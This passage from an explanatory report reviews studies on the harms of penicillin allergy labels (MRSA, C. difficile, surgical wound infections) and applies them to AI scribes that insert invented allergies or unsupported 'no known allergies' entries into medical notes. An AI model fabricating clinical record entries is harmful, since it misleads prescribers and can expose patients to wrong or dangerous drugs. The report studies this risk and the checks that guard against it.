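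The best-known evidence on the label's effects comes from Blumenthal, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Risk of meticillin resistant Staphylococcus aureus and Clostridium difficile in patients with a documented penicillin allergy*. They used British general practice records to compare 64,141 adults who had the label with 237,258 adults of the same age and sex who didn't, and followed them for six years on average. Meticillin resistant *S. aureus* (MRSA) bacteria resist many common antibiotics. *C. difficile* causes severe diarrhoea, often after antibiotics have killed off competing gut bacteria.

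| Infection during follow-up | With a penicillin allergy label | Without the label | Increase in risk after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRSA | 442 (6.9 per 1,000) | 923 (3.9 per 1,000) | 69% |
| *C. difficile* | 442 (6.9 per 1,000) | 1,246 (5.3 per 1,000) | 26% |

The label probably raises infection risk by changing which antibiotics patients receive. Patients with the label received about four times as many courses of macrolides and of clindamycin as the comparison group, and twice as many of fluoroquinolones. These drugs can replace penicillin, but some act on a wider range of bacteria or carry a higher risk of *C. difficile*. The researchers estimated that greater use of alternative antibiotics accounted for 55% of the extra MRSA risk and 35% of the extra *C. difficile* risk.

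The rest may come from antibiotics given in hospital, which general practice records can miss, or from differences in health that the adjustment didn't capture. The study can't prove that the label caused the infections. Even if it did, the added risk to any one patient is small, about three extra cases of MRSA and one or two of *C. difficile* per 1,000 people over six years, though the cases could add up across millions of notes.

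The label also affects surgery. In *The Impact of a Reported Penicillin Allergy on Surgical Site Infection Risk*, Blumenthal, Ryan and colleagues (2018) studied 8,385 patients at a Boston hospital. Of those who reported a penicillin allergy, 12% received cefazolin, the usual antibiotic for preventing wound infections, compared with 92% of the others. The patients who reported the allergy had about 50% higher odds of a wound infection, and the substitute antibiotics explained the whole increase.

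All of these labels came from people. Nobody appears to have followed patients whose allergy label came from an AI scribe, so harm from those labels can only be inferred. The inference is reasonable where a prescriber relies on the record, because prescribing software responds to an allergy entry the same way whether a person or an AI made it.

An invented label may do less damage on average, though, because the patient doesn't believe it. People who believe they are allergic tell every doctor, which keeps the label on their record. If a doctor asks the man with the sore throat what happened when he took penicillin, he will say that nothing did, or that he has never heard of the allergy, and the doctor can investigate and correct the entry. The label is most dangerous when he can't answer, for instance if he arrives at hospital unconscious with a serious infection. The same applies to the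 aspirin allergy that Fox and colleagues found in a chest-pain note.

Unlike an invented allergy label, a real one has a benefit to weigh against its harms, because it protects the minority of labelled patients who would react to the drug.

### An unsupported "no known allergies"

The opposite error can cause harm much faster. If the man does have a penicillin allergy but the note reads "no known allergies", a doctor may prescribe amoxicillin, and he could start to have a severe reaction within minutes of taking it.

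A false entry of "no known allergies" would seldom harm a patient. Suppose a scribe writes it for 1,000 American patients whom nobody asked about allergies. About 100 would have reported a penicillin allergy if asked, but testing would confirm the allergy in only about five of them. Some of the other patients would be allergic to different drugs. The false entry can cause harm only if somebody prescribes the drug in question, and even then an older entry on the coded allergy list may trigger a warning. The risk is greatest for a new patient whose allergy is recorded nowhere else.

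A false "no known allergies" entry is probably harder to catch in review than an invented penicillin allergy, which is a specific claim that may surprise a doctor who knows the patient. Most notes contain "no known allergies", and it is true of most patients, so even an attentive reader has little reason to question it. NICE's instruction to confirm allergies with the patient before prescribing any drug guards against both errors, provided that doctors follow it even when the allergy field is already filled in.
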